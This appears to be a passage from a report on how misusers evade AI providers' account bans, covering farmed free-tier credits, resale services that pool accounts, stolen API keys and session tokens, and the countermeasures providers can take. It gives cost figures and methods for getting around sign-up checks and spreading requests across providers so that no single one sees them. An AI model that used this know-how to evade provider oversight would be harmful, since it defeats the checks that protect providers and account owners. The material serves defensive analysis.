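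A limit of three accounts per phone number would not have hindered any of these operations, and there were no other accounts to link. They produced a lot of text, but each request was for an article or a translation, which a provider might not recognise as propaganda without knowing where it would appear. Providers learned this from outside tips in two of the three cases.

Anthropic mentions influence operators who rotated accounts, used foreign phone numbers or reached Claude through intermediaries, but it gives no figures. Many operators also used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. OpenAI doesn't allow access to ChatGPT from Russia or China, but in February, June, August and October 2026 it reported banning users from one or both countries. In each report, some of those users had connected through VPNs.

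The August case shows that an operation may need little from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Investigators followed the posts to the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copied from elsewhere. This minor use of its model led OpenAI to an operation that nobody had reported before.

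In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation and a Russian one that it called Dark Clark. The Russian operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI rated it Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's content spreads. OpenAI had never disrupted an operation rated that high, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior.

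The operation also ran a research centre with employees in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what the centre published seemed to be their own research. Closing the ChatGPT accounts made the operators' office work harder but would not have stopped the centre from publishing. Exposing who controlled the centre may have done more damage, because its staff and readers could then find out.

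The table sets out what OpenAI and Anthropic published about ten of these operations.

| Operation and source | Accounts | What exposed or linked them | Other companies' models | Return after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeCreep (OpenAI, June 2025) | A cluster, no number | Automated detection; link not explained | None reported | None reported |
| STORM-2035 (OpenAI, June 2025) | No number | Not explained | None reported | Yes |
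| Philippine marketing company (OpenAI, June 2025) | No number | Technical and behavioural indicators | None reported | Several attempts |
| Russian-speaking malware operator (OpenAI, October 2025) | A "small number" | Same code in many conversations; Telegram posts | None reported | None reported |
| Korean-language group (OpenAI, October 2025) | "Many", no number | Shared active hours; overlap with Trellix's findings | None reported | None reported |
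| Chinese-language phishing group (OpenAI, October 2025) | A cluster, no number | Email address also used for phishing; overlap with other companies' findings | Researched DeepSeek | None reported |
| Stop News (OpenAI, October 2025) | A set, no number | Same fake news outlets | Video tools, not identified | Yes |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles (OpenAI, February 2026) | One | Lead from Meta | Gemini | None reported |
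| User linked to Chinese law enforcement (OpenAI, February 2026) | One | Not explained | DeepSeek and Qwen, by the user's account | None reported |
| Central African radio (Anthropic, September 2026) | One | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | None reported | None reported |

### What providers gain from a ban

Providers can reasonably answer that a ban doesn't have to be permanent to be useful, because it interrupts work in progress. This matters more when the model is doing most of the work. In 2025 OpenAI mainly described people who asked ChatGPT for help with code. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing hackers who gave Claude a goal and left it to break into networks. In one case, criminals with suspected ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own,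 did nearly all the work. Closing an account in the middle of such an attack stops most of the work, at least until the attackers get another account or a stolen API key.

Investigators also learn from what misusers type. The ScopeCreep developer revealed live servers, and several propaganda teams had ChatGPT edit reports on their own methods. Anthropic used the behaviour of the operator in the Central African Republic to build automated detection for similar operations. Buying a new phone number is easier than developing a new way of working, so this kind of detection may still work when a banned operator returns.

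Other companies can act on the leads. Besides the "Manuel Godsin" account, Meta led OpenAI to a Chinese operation that posted on both sides of American political disputes. OpenAI's discovery of ScopeCreep led to a takedown by a code-hosting company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and open sources among the ways the company finds misuse. Publishing findings also helps, as OpenAI made the connection to A2Z through Anthropic's report. Sharing is the main remedy when a banned operator moves to another provider, because the new provider can then look for someone it has never banned.

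### Threat reports as evidence

The reports show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but they are poor evidence of how common each kind is, because they cover only operators whom a provider caught and chose to write about. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. The reports probably under-represent operators who use throwaway accounts successfully, because if nobody links an operator's accounts, they seem to belong to many unrelated people who each made one odd request.

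Few of the reports include totals. OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025, or about two a month, on a service with hundreds of millions of users. An Anthropic analysis draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week. Those accounts could belong to 832 different people, or to far fewer who kept opening new ones.

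OpenAI's October 2025 report hints at how much misuse remains unseen. The company wrote that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimated that this happens up to three times more often than its use for scams. These figures imply at least several hundred thousand uses for scams every month. The report describes a handful of scam networks, which may account for much of that total, but OpenAI does not provide the figures to check.

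The time from first misuse to ban is also usually unreported. Anthropic wrote that it stopped LKM's network early, before the network had built a real audience. The ban was early only in the sense that few people had read the network's articles. The agency registered its websites in mid-2025, and the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites were months old by then and had published nearly 9,000 articles.

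Estimates of harm often depend on what the misusers typed. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. A propagandist who reports to a superior has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic cannot see what happens to an influence operation's material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies' data.

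Low readership is weak evidence that a ban worked, because most of the propaganda in these reports attracted little attention even before the provider acted. In one case, a Russian network used a single prompt to generate seven posts. One received over 150,000 views on X from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. If so, cutting off the network's access to ChatGPT would do little to reduce its reach.

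The companies are also reporting on their own performance, and sometimes on their own critics. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers Chinese campaigns against OpenAI itself and against the American data centres it needs. Still, the company found that the campaigns had attracted almost no attention, which suggests it was not trying to make them look dangerous. It also lowered its rating of Stop News when outside researchers showed that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. Findings that outsiders can check, such as matching text on public websites, deserve more trust than claims about who was behind an account, which usually rest on data that only the provider holds.

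None of the reports includes a count of mistaken bans. OpenAI acknowledges that much of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone", where the same request for a translation or a piece of code could come from a criminal or an ordinary customer. It looks for patterns of behaviour rather than single requests, partly to avoid disrupting everyday users. But the patterns can be ambiguous too, because many people use a VPN or a temporary email address for privacy, and colleagues in one office may work on the same code at the same hours.

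## Automated sign-ups and the resale of free credits

AI companies and cloud platforms often give new customers a free benefit, such as a trial subscription or a credit toward their first bills. Free-tier abuse means signing up repeatedly to collect an offer that each customer is meant to get once. In the cost model, a new account costs *c*, but if it comes with $100 of free use, its owner may be able to sell that use for more than *c*. Account farming, the creation or purchase of accounts in bulk, can therefore be a business for people who don't care what their buyers ask the AI model to write.

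### Two China-linked groups in Google's report

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw hacking groups cycling through accounts, including two with links to China that it labels UNC6201 and UNC5673. Google saw UNC6201 try to automate its sign-ups, while UNC5673 used software for running an account pool.

UNC6201 tried to use a publicly available program that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them, presumably to avoid being billed. Google says the program "allegedly" registers the account, gets past the test meant to keep out bots, completes the phone check, confirms the account's status and then cancels. Google also reports only "attempted use", so the group may never have got a working account this way. In an appendix to its report, Google states more flatly that hackers used such programs to register premium accounts in high volume, but it doesn't name a group or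 give a number.

UNC5673 has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. It pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, so a ban by Google would have left the Claude and OpenAI accounts working, and no single provider could have seen all of the group's requests. Google does not disclose how many accounts the group had, how it got them or what it asked the models.

Google suggests that providers look for the network traces of pooling software. This can link accounts even if each has its own email address and phone number, because their requests still pass through the same equipment. The software also has legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's own requests across several models, so a match is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove misuse.

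### A service that resells AWS's sign-up credit

Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, investigated the market for cheap AI access in the summer of 2026. It found more than half a dozen services advertising on criminal forums and messaging apps, and considers these services a fraction of the total. The Chinese-language part of this market appears to be much larger.

One service sold access to Claude for 5–15% of the official price per token, the small unit of text by which providers bill. Its website explained the method. AWS gave new customers a $100 credit that they could spend on Bedrock. The reseller pooled accounts that had this credit and sent each of its own customers' requests through one of them. These customers paid in cryptocurrency and received a key to the reseller's API, so they never needed an account with AWS or Anthropic. A configuration mistake revealed that the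 service had 881 registered users, of whom 872 were active.

Okta calls it "probable" that fraudulent registrations supplied the accounts, but it did not trace them. The reseller's advertising mentions buying accounts, so someone else may have created them. The number of accounts in the pool is also unknown. As a hypothetical example, if each active user consumed $100 worth of Claude a month at official prices, the reseller would need 872 new credits every month and would take in about $8,700 by charging a tenth of the official price. Because the accounts were on Bedrock, detecting the pool would be up to AWS, not Anthropic.

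A second service, with fewer than 1,000 users, claimed to use credits meant for startups. Startup credits can be far larger. Google offers up to $350,000 to AI startups and Anthropic up to $100,000, though startups have to apply for Anthropic's. An example in the service's documentation contained a marker typical of Google's cloud platform, but Okta found no such marker when it tested the service, so the source of its access remains uncertain.

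Okta reported its findings to Anthropic, AWS, Google and the network company Cloudflare, which was shielding the first service's website. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the site but declined to act against another of the service's domains. Okta does not say what the other three companies did.

Okta also examined sign-ups at an AI video company that offers free trials. Between June 2023 and July 2026, the logs recorded over 105,000 attempts from 251 internet addresses that were probably connected to bots. Okta doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. Some sign-ups used disposable email addresses, but the most common email provider was an ordinary Chinese one, and Okta thinks it highly probable that people in China were getting around regional restrictions. Many of them may only have wanted to make videos.

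Okta has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells protection against fraudulent sign-ups and recommends its own products at the end. Its judgement about which sign-ups came from bots rests on data that outsiders can't check, so it is weaker evidence than the reseller's description of its own method and the exposed user count.

### What an account costs and what its credit brings in

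Suppose an account comes with a credit worth *V* at official prices, and a reseller sells access at a fraction *r* of those prices. If the reseller sells a share *s* of the credit before the provider closes the account, the account brings in *r* × *s* × *V*. Farming accounts is profitable as long as this is more than the cost per account, *c*.

A reseller who sells a $100 credit at 10% of its face value earns $10 if the provider doesn't close the account early. At the Claude reseller's prices of 5–15%, the account earns $5 to $15. If the provider closes the account when half the credit is gone, the $10 falls to $5. In every case, the provider gives away far more than the reseller earns, at least at list prices.

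The best public data on costs concern phone checks. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to receive a sign-up code on one of their phone numbers. Its *Methodology* lists AWS and OpenAI among the platforms covered. The averages below cover all tracked platforms in the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The other prices come from *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey by the security company DomainTools of websites that advertise ready-made accounts.

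| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phone check, United Kingdom | $0.10 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone check, United States | $0.26 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone check, Australia | $3.24 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone check, Japan | $4.93 | University of Cambridge |
| Gmail account | From about $1.37 | DomainTools |
| Ready-made AWS account | $30, $45 or $70 | DomainTools |

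Even the Japanese price is less than half the $10 that a resold credit brings in. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers behind the index, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

A cheap number doesn't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked only 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's. If a farmer had to pay for every failure, a 21% success rate would raise the price per working American number from $0.26 to about $1.24.

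Adding a Gmail account brings the total to $2.61. At that cost, a farmer could lose nearly three-quarters of their accounts before selling any credit and still break even at $10 per surviving account. The total leaves out labour, internet connections and any payment card, so the real margin is smaller.

The ready-made AWS accounts are too expensive for this business. If credit resells at 10% of its face value, a $30 account must hold $300 of credit for the reseller to break even. The Claude reseller therefore probably pays less than the advertised prices, farms its own accounts or finds accounts with larger credits. DomainTools suggests that the three prices may correspond to different credit levels or computing limits. The advertised prices also don't prove that the accounts exist or work. One seller offered access to the video company for $40 and promised that the trial would turn into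 a paid membership. Okta found that the promise was a lie and that a criminal forum had already banned the seller, who had a history of defrauding customers.

Resellers could afford to pay more for each account on other cloud platforms. *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists credits of $300 at Google Cloud and $200 at Microsoft Azure. At the same resale price, these would bring in $30 and $20 if a reseller could spend them entirely on models that customers want.

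### The people who buy resold access

The person who farms free credits may never meet the person who misuses the model. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Willison (2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation into resellers, most of them apparently in China, whose sources include free trials. Their customers want cheap tokens or a way around geographic restrictions. Some customers collect a model's answers to train another model on them (distillation) without the provider's permission.

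Much of the demand seems to be for harmless uses. Claire Vo, who runs a small company that makes an AI tool for product managers, lost tens of thousands of dollars to people who farmed its free trials, resold its promotional codes and used the tool for general computing. In *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder*, Vo (2026) says she accidentally paid for maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite.

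Someone who intends misuse can buy from the same reseller without paying to open accounts. A customer of the Claude reseller pays 85–95% less than the provider's normal price, rather than that price plus *c*/*q*, so misuse through throwaway accounts becomes cheaper than honest use.

Resale also makes bans much less effective. If AWS closes an account because one customer requested malware, the reseller loses only the remaining credit, which would have brought in at most $10 at a 10% resale price. The customer's next request goes through another account. AWS might see only one suspicious request among many ordinary ones from other customers, much as OpenAI saw only one conversation per account in the ScopeCreep case. The reseller could tell the customers apart but has little reason to investigate them.

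A hacking group may still prefer its own pool of accounts, because a reseller can read everything its customers send. The group would then value a $100 credit at up to $100, the amount it would otherwise pay the provider, rather than the $10 a reseller gets, so even the $30 AWS account could be worth the money. Measures that put resellers out of business may therefore fail to stop a group that farms accounts for its own use.

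### How common free-tier abuse is

Most of the available figures come from Stripe, a payments company that also sells fraud detection. Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, said that token thieves make up one in six new sign-ups at AI companies (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking…*). *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*, by a Stripe executive (Singh, 2026), puts the share linked to multi-account abuse at more than one in six. But Stripe's figure was only about 7% in an interview published by Every. These figures may measure different things, and a sign-up that Stripe links to abuse is not necessarily a successful theft.

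Stripe's growth figures are also hard to compare. Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. In May, another Stripe executive told Roberts that trial abuse had "more than doubled" in six months. Some of the increase in detections may be due to better detection.

The loss per trial is modest. According to Lin and Wang, Stripe blocked 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies in two months and saved the companies an estimated $4.4 million, or $8 per trial. Resold at 10% of its value, $8 of computing brings in 80 cents. At the prices above, that covers an American phone check, but not a phone check and a Gmail account together.

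For a startup, the cost of each paying customer can matter more. Roberts reports that blocking fraudulent accounts raised one Stripe client's conversion rate from one trial user in 25 to one in three. If each trial cost $20, that change would cut the company's spending on trials from $500 to $60 for each customer it gained. But the conversion rate doesn't measure how many honest people were turned away. Out of 100 trials, four users would originally have paid, so to reach one in three without losing any of them, the company must have blocked 88. Some of those 88 may have been honest people who would have tried the product without buying it.

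Stripe claims 95% precision in blocking fraudulent trials, which means that about one in 20 blocked trials is legitimate. If this held for the 550,000 blocked trials, about 27,500 of them would have been legitimate. That is a lot of people, but the precision is much higher than in the Tumbler Ridge example, where only about one in 12 blocked people had been banned before. Free-tier abuse is easier to filter because it is more common. If 100 of 600 sign-ups are abusive, a filter that catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest blocks 90 abusers and five honest people, for a precision of about 95%. If only 7% of sign-ups are abusive, the same filter's precision falls to about 87%.

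### Changing how free credit is paid out

A provider can make farming less profitable by changing the credit itself. The table compares several invented policies, assuming that a farmer resells credit at 10% of its face value.

| Policy | Farmer's income per account | What an honest newcomer gets |
|---|---|---|
| $100 at sign-up | $10 | $100 immediately |
| $15 at sign-up | $1.50 | $15 |
| $25 at sign-up, $75 after a month | $4 | $100 after a month |
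| $100 at sign-up, with a limit of $5 a day | $1 | $100 over 20 days |
| No free credit | Nothing | Nothing |

The smaller free credit makes resale unprofitable without detecting fake accounts, because a reseller would get less for it than the $1.63 that an American phone check and a Gmail account cost together. But honest new users also get $85 less in credit.

Delaying part of the credit only makes honest newcomers wait, but it depends on the provider detecting farmed accounts. The $4 figure assumes that the provider closes 80% of them during the first month, after the farmer has sold the initial $25 credit. The delay resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, but farmers can wait too. DomainTools found one shop charging $9 for a new Twitter account and $20 for an old one, and warns of accounts that farmers leave dormant for months. A provider can make waiting less useful to farmers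 by giving the later credit only to accounts that show normal activity.

AWS delays part of its free credit. In July 2025, it announced $100 at sign-up and up to $100 more for trying certain services, including Bedrock. But the Claude reseller needed only the $100 given at sign-up.

The daily limit gives the provider time to act. According to Roberts, thieves use AI agents to use up tokens in minutes, before anyone can investigate. If the provider needs two days to find a farmed account, a limit of $5 a day leaves the farmer with only $10 of credit, which would sell for $1. If it needs 20 days, the limit achieves nothing. Most honest newcomers would hardly notice the limit, but a programmer testing a demanding application might reach it within an hour. AWS has a related rule that excludes services from its free plan if they would immediately consume the whole credit.

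Limits on the number of sign-ups from one internet address are less dependable. The 105,000 sign-up attempts at the video company came to more than 400 per address, but that is only about one every three days over three years. If the attempts had been evenly spread, an hourly limit would have missed them all. The bots probably worked in bursts, which are easier to catch, but a limit that catches bursts could also block students signing up in the same class.

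### Card checks, passkeys and the end of free trials

Requiring a payment card raises *c*, because a farmer can't use the same card repeatedly without linking the accounts. Stripe's *How to prevent free trial abuse in SaaS and AI products* recommends it for this reason. Stripe also says that abusers use prepaid cards or cancel as soon as they get access, so a card check works better if the provider examines the card's type and history. The check shuts out honest people who have no card, and others may not want to give their card details just to try a product.

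AWS has recently relaxed its card check. In August 2026, it required a valid payment method to verify identity and prevent abuse, according to its free-tier FAQ. By November, after launching a new sign-up process, it no longer required one from most new customers, though it may still ask for one in some cases. AWS says new customers can sign up with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account. This relies on the account provider's checks, but a Google account that costs $1.37 is a weak substitute for a card. AWS may have other ways to spot people farming free credits, or it may have decided that the card check cost it more in lost customers than it saved.

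Okta recommends requiring a passkey, a login credential that a phone, computer or security key stores and that the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. It argues that automated attackers can't mass-produce passkeys, and says it has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. But few services require a passkey to open an account, so farmers have had little reason to try. A passkey also doesn't show that its owner is new, since one device can hold passkeys for several accounts. Requiring one may stop simple bots with little inconvenience to people with recent phones, but people who rely on old or shared devices could have trouble signing up.

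A provider can limit these checks to sign-ups that look risky, as Stripe's *How to detect fake users and multiaccount sign-up abuse* recommends. An honest person who was flagged would then have to show a card or wait for the credit, which is much better than being refused. The burden would still fall more often on people who use a VPN or share a connection with someone farming free credits.

Some companies have stopped offering free trials. Vo ended hers permanently after fraud had taken up almost all of her engineering time. Ending trials removes the farmer's income entirely, but honest newcomers then have to pay before they know whether the product is useful, and Roberts notes that startups without trials find it harder to grow. Resellers can also turn to stolen accounts, and a criminal willing to pay for a subscription can still sign up.

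## Stolen accounts and API keys

A thief who takes over someone else's account doesn't have to sign up. The owner has already passed the provider's checks and is billed for the thief's use. The best-documented case is that of a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which sold access to OpenAI's image models through API keys stolen from Microsoft's customers. Microsoft sued the group in December 2024.

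### How Storm-2139 got and resold access

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its cloud platform, Azure. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that somebody was using customers' API keys to make prohibited content. It investigated and found that the keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

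Masada wrote for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit in January 2025, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, that the group had exploited credentials "scraped from public websites". Microsoft alleges systematic theft in its complaint but says it does not know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. Both statements can be true if only some of the keys came from public pages. Programmers sometimes leave a key in code they publish, and thieves run software that searches for such mistakes. Microsoft also found that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in breached data.

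Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users, who made the images. Providers often sold several levels of service at different prices, which Microsoft does not disclose. A user's request went through a relay server and reached Azure with a stolen key attached, so users needed neither an Azure account nor much technical skill. Someone who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users. The figure is weak evidence because suspected members were writing to the lawyers at the time to blame one another.

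Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Three of the seven unnamed users Microsoft sued apparently made nothing that broke the company's rules. The group also had access to other companies' models, in one case through what appear to be stolen Google credentials. Replacing every Azure key would therefore not have stopped the group from operating.

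### What the lawsuit achieved

Microsoft invalidated the stolen keys and gave the customers new ones. It says the misuse continued until at least 17 September 2024, about seven weeks after the discovery, but does not say whether any single key worked for that long.

Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case as filed on 19 December in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft used the site to gather evidence and disrupt sales. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, some members of the network posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online.

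In February Microsoft named four defendants it accuses of supplying the group's infrastructure: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* noted that the company was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

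Microsoft claims damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations under one part of copyright law, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. It makes a second claim of the same size for supplying the tools. Even if Microsoft won, it would have difficulty collecting the money from people in several countries.

Little is public about what happened next. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of cases that runs to June 2026, reports that the seizure cut off the group's revenue but mentions no arrest, sentence or judgment. Microsoft would probably have included such an outcome, since the list reports prison sentences in Egypt for a group that sold phishing kits. In the complaint, Microsoft predicted that the defendants would resume if they obtained more keys.

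### The account's owner and its user

Azure's OpenAI service already had stricter entry rules than an ordinary chatbot. Microsoft restricted it to customers who met eligibility criteria, and Azure customers had to give an accurate name, location and contact details. Checking the passport of every customer's director would not have helped, because it would have shown Microsoft who owned each account but not who was sending the requests.

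An identity check at sign-up establishes who opened the account, and providers can treat the account's API key as a stand-in for that customer because the customer is usually the one using it. But the key shows only that the sender has a copy of it, so if someone steals the key, the thief's requests appear under the customer's verified name.

The owner also faces the consequences. In this case the thieves used up balances that customers had paid for. Microsoft's terms make customers responsible for any use of their accounts that breaks the rules. When Microsoft confirms enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. Replacing a stolen key is much better than suspending the account, because it shuts out the thief and lets the customer carry on. To do that, the provider first has to recognise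 the theft. If it bans the owner instead, the thief can switch to the next stolen key.

A referral to the police has the same weakness. Officers could have found Van Rootselaar through the name on her account, but if the account had been stolen, the name would have led them to the victim of the theft. Similarly, Kirk (2026) writes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that investigators find it much harder to trace a hacking attack to its source if the attacker used someone else's AI account.

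In the cost model, *c* becomes the price of a stolen credential, and the thief can use as much as the owner's account allows instead of a $100 sign-up credit. The thief also inherits the owner's good record and so avoids the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe for newcomers. The accounts are also harder to link, because they belong to unrelated people and only the thieves' requests have something in common, such as a shared relay.

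### The trade in hijacked accounts

In September 2026, Okta followed its research on free credits with a study of stolen AI accounts, *Signing in without actually signing in*. The study reports three recent losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in AI credits at a company that tests AI, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. Okta attributes the $600,000 loss to a stolen API key. It does not say whether the providers forgave any of the bills.

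Many stolen credentials come from infostealers, malware such as ScopeCreep that copies login data from infected computers. Infostealers take API keys and also session tokens, which websites store in the browser to keep users logged in between visits. Someone who copies a valid token to another computer may be able to enter the account without a password or a second login step.

Okta examined a collection of stolen data that a seller had released for free on the messaging app Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract subscribers. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The table lists some of the session tokens Okta found.

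| Provider | Tokens | Not expired on 2 August | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor, a coding tool | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens depends on counting Google's, which give access to email and everything else in a Google account. Anthropic's tokens are a better guide to AI accounts, and about 7% of the machines had them. Even an unexpired token may not work if the provider or owner has ended the session. Okta also found 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other services. That is few for so many machines, but one key without a spending limit can be enough to cause a loss like the $600,000 one.

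Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes sellers operating much like ordinary shops, with round-the-clock support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. But its example marketplace is the Claude reseller that said it used AWS sign-up credits. Kirk's 70–90% discount figure also covers both hijacked accounts and fraudulent sign-ups, so it doesn't give a separate price for stolen access.

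### Keys stolen through LiteLLM

A company can lose its API keys even if no employee publishes one or downloads a fake game. LiteLLM is a widely used software package that lets a program send requests to models from several providers, so a machine that runs it may hold keys for several of them.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to a security scanner that the developers used to check their software, and which attackers had apparently compromised first. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged server were not affected, because it used only specified earlier versions of its components.

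LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, but heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* gives a period of more than five hours. The same article cites an estimate of 3.4 million downloads a day. At an even rate, that would be about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and about 760,000 in the longer period. Both figures overstate the number of victims, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many would have requested an older version.

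Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the LiteLLM compromise to criminals it calls TeamPCP, who also compromised other software projects. They stole cloud credentials, including AWS keys, and made money from them through ransomware and extortion groups. Google warned that the LiteLLM compromise could also expose many AI keys, but it did not report how many the attackers took or whether anyone used them to run models. The case is good evidence that thieves can reach AI keys in bulk, but it is much weaker evidence about AI misuse.

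### Defences that apply after sign-up

A spending limit is the simplest way to contain a theft. Suppose a company normally spends $50 a day and a thief uses another $5,000 a day. If nobody notices for five days, the thief takes $25,000 worth of computing, which would sell for $2,500 at 10% of its original price. With a limit of $100 a day, the thief gets at most $500 worth, which would sell for $50. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set limits, but a customer who hasn't thought about theft may not set one. A low limit can also interrupt the company's own service on a busy day, or whenever a thief uses it up.

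Short-lived credentials expire before a thief can sell them. Many of the tokens in Okta's data were designed to last between a few minutes and an hour. But the browser or app uses a longer-lived credential to get new ones, and an infostealer may take that too. A newer method ties a session to one device, so a copied token fails elsewhere. Google Chrome for Windows has supported this method since March 2026, but each website also has to adopt it. A customer can restrict an API key to known internet addresses, which works well for a company server but badly for a programmer who travels.

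Leak scanning means searching code for exposed keys before thieves find them. Microsoft advises customers to check code before publishing it and to replace keys regularly. Scanning code won't find a key that malware copied from a laptop, so some organisations also monitor collections of stolen data and reset the accounts they find there.

Providers can also look for sudden changes in how an account is used. This is easier than judging a new account, because the provider can compare current use with the owner's past use. An accounting firm that suddenly requests thousands of images at night is suspicious even if every image is harmless. Thieves can disguise their location, but it is harder for them to imitate the firm's normal work and still get what they want from the model. Okta reports that some AI providers respond to signs of theft by logging the user out and removing the stored payment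 card. A false alarm delays an honest customer by a few minutes, which does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

A provider can repeat an identity check before a risky action, such as raising a spending limit, creating an API key or using a restricted capability. Asking for a passkey or a new selfie would test whether the current user is the account's owner, which a session token can't prove because it can be stolen. No person is present to answer a check when software sends API requests, so the provider has to check when somebody creates the key. OpenAI's phone check applies only to a customer's first key, so it would not stop a thief from adding a key to an account that already had one.

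### Whether identity checks make stolen accounts more valuable

*The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, published in June 2026 on InfoStealers, a site run by the security company Hudson Rock, argues that identity checks will fail because criminals can buy accounts that have already passed them. It appeared after the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and it predicts a profitable new market in verified accounts. Its evidence consists of forum advertisements for such accounts, more than 30,000 stolen corporate credentials related to OpenAI, and the experience of cryptocurrency exchanges. It does not compare prices before and after a new check. Hudson Rock sells information about infostealer infections, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

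Okta agrees that AI accounts are becoming more valuable to thieves, but it attributes this to the rising price of AI. It provides no price history either. The claim about identity checks is therefore an inference.

Identity checks could raise the price of stolen verified accounts, but only to a point. Suppose a new account costs $2, and paying someone else to pass a document check adds $40. A buyer who needs a verified account might then pay up to $42 for a stolen one. But infostealers collect AI logins along with other data, and sellers give some of them away, so competition could keep the price far below $42. A check could even lower the value of most stolen Claude accounts, because Anthropic verifies only some users, and a thief with an unverified account would still face the check when trying to use a restricted capability. If Anthropic also repeated the check for verified accounts at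 that point, buyers would have much less reason to pay extra for them.

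## Tens of thousands of accounts behind resellers

Farmed and stolen accounts often end up in a reseller's account pool. Some of the largest known pools carried requests for Chinese AI companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

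Anthropic says the three companies wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model without permission can save a company much of the time and money it would need to develop the same abilities itself.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Across all three, the average was about 670 exchanges per account. If an account costs $2, it adds only about 0.3 cents to the cost of each exchange. Usage per account varied widely, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

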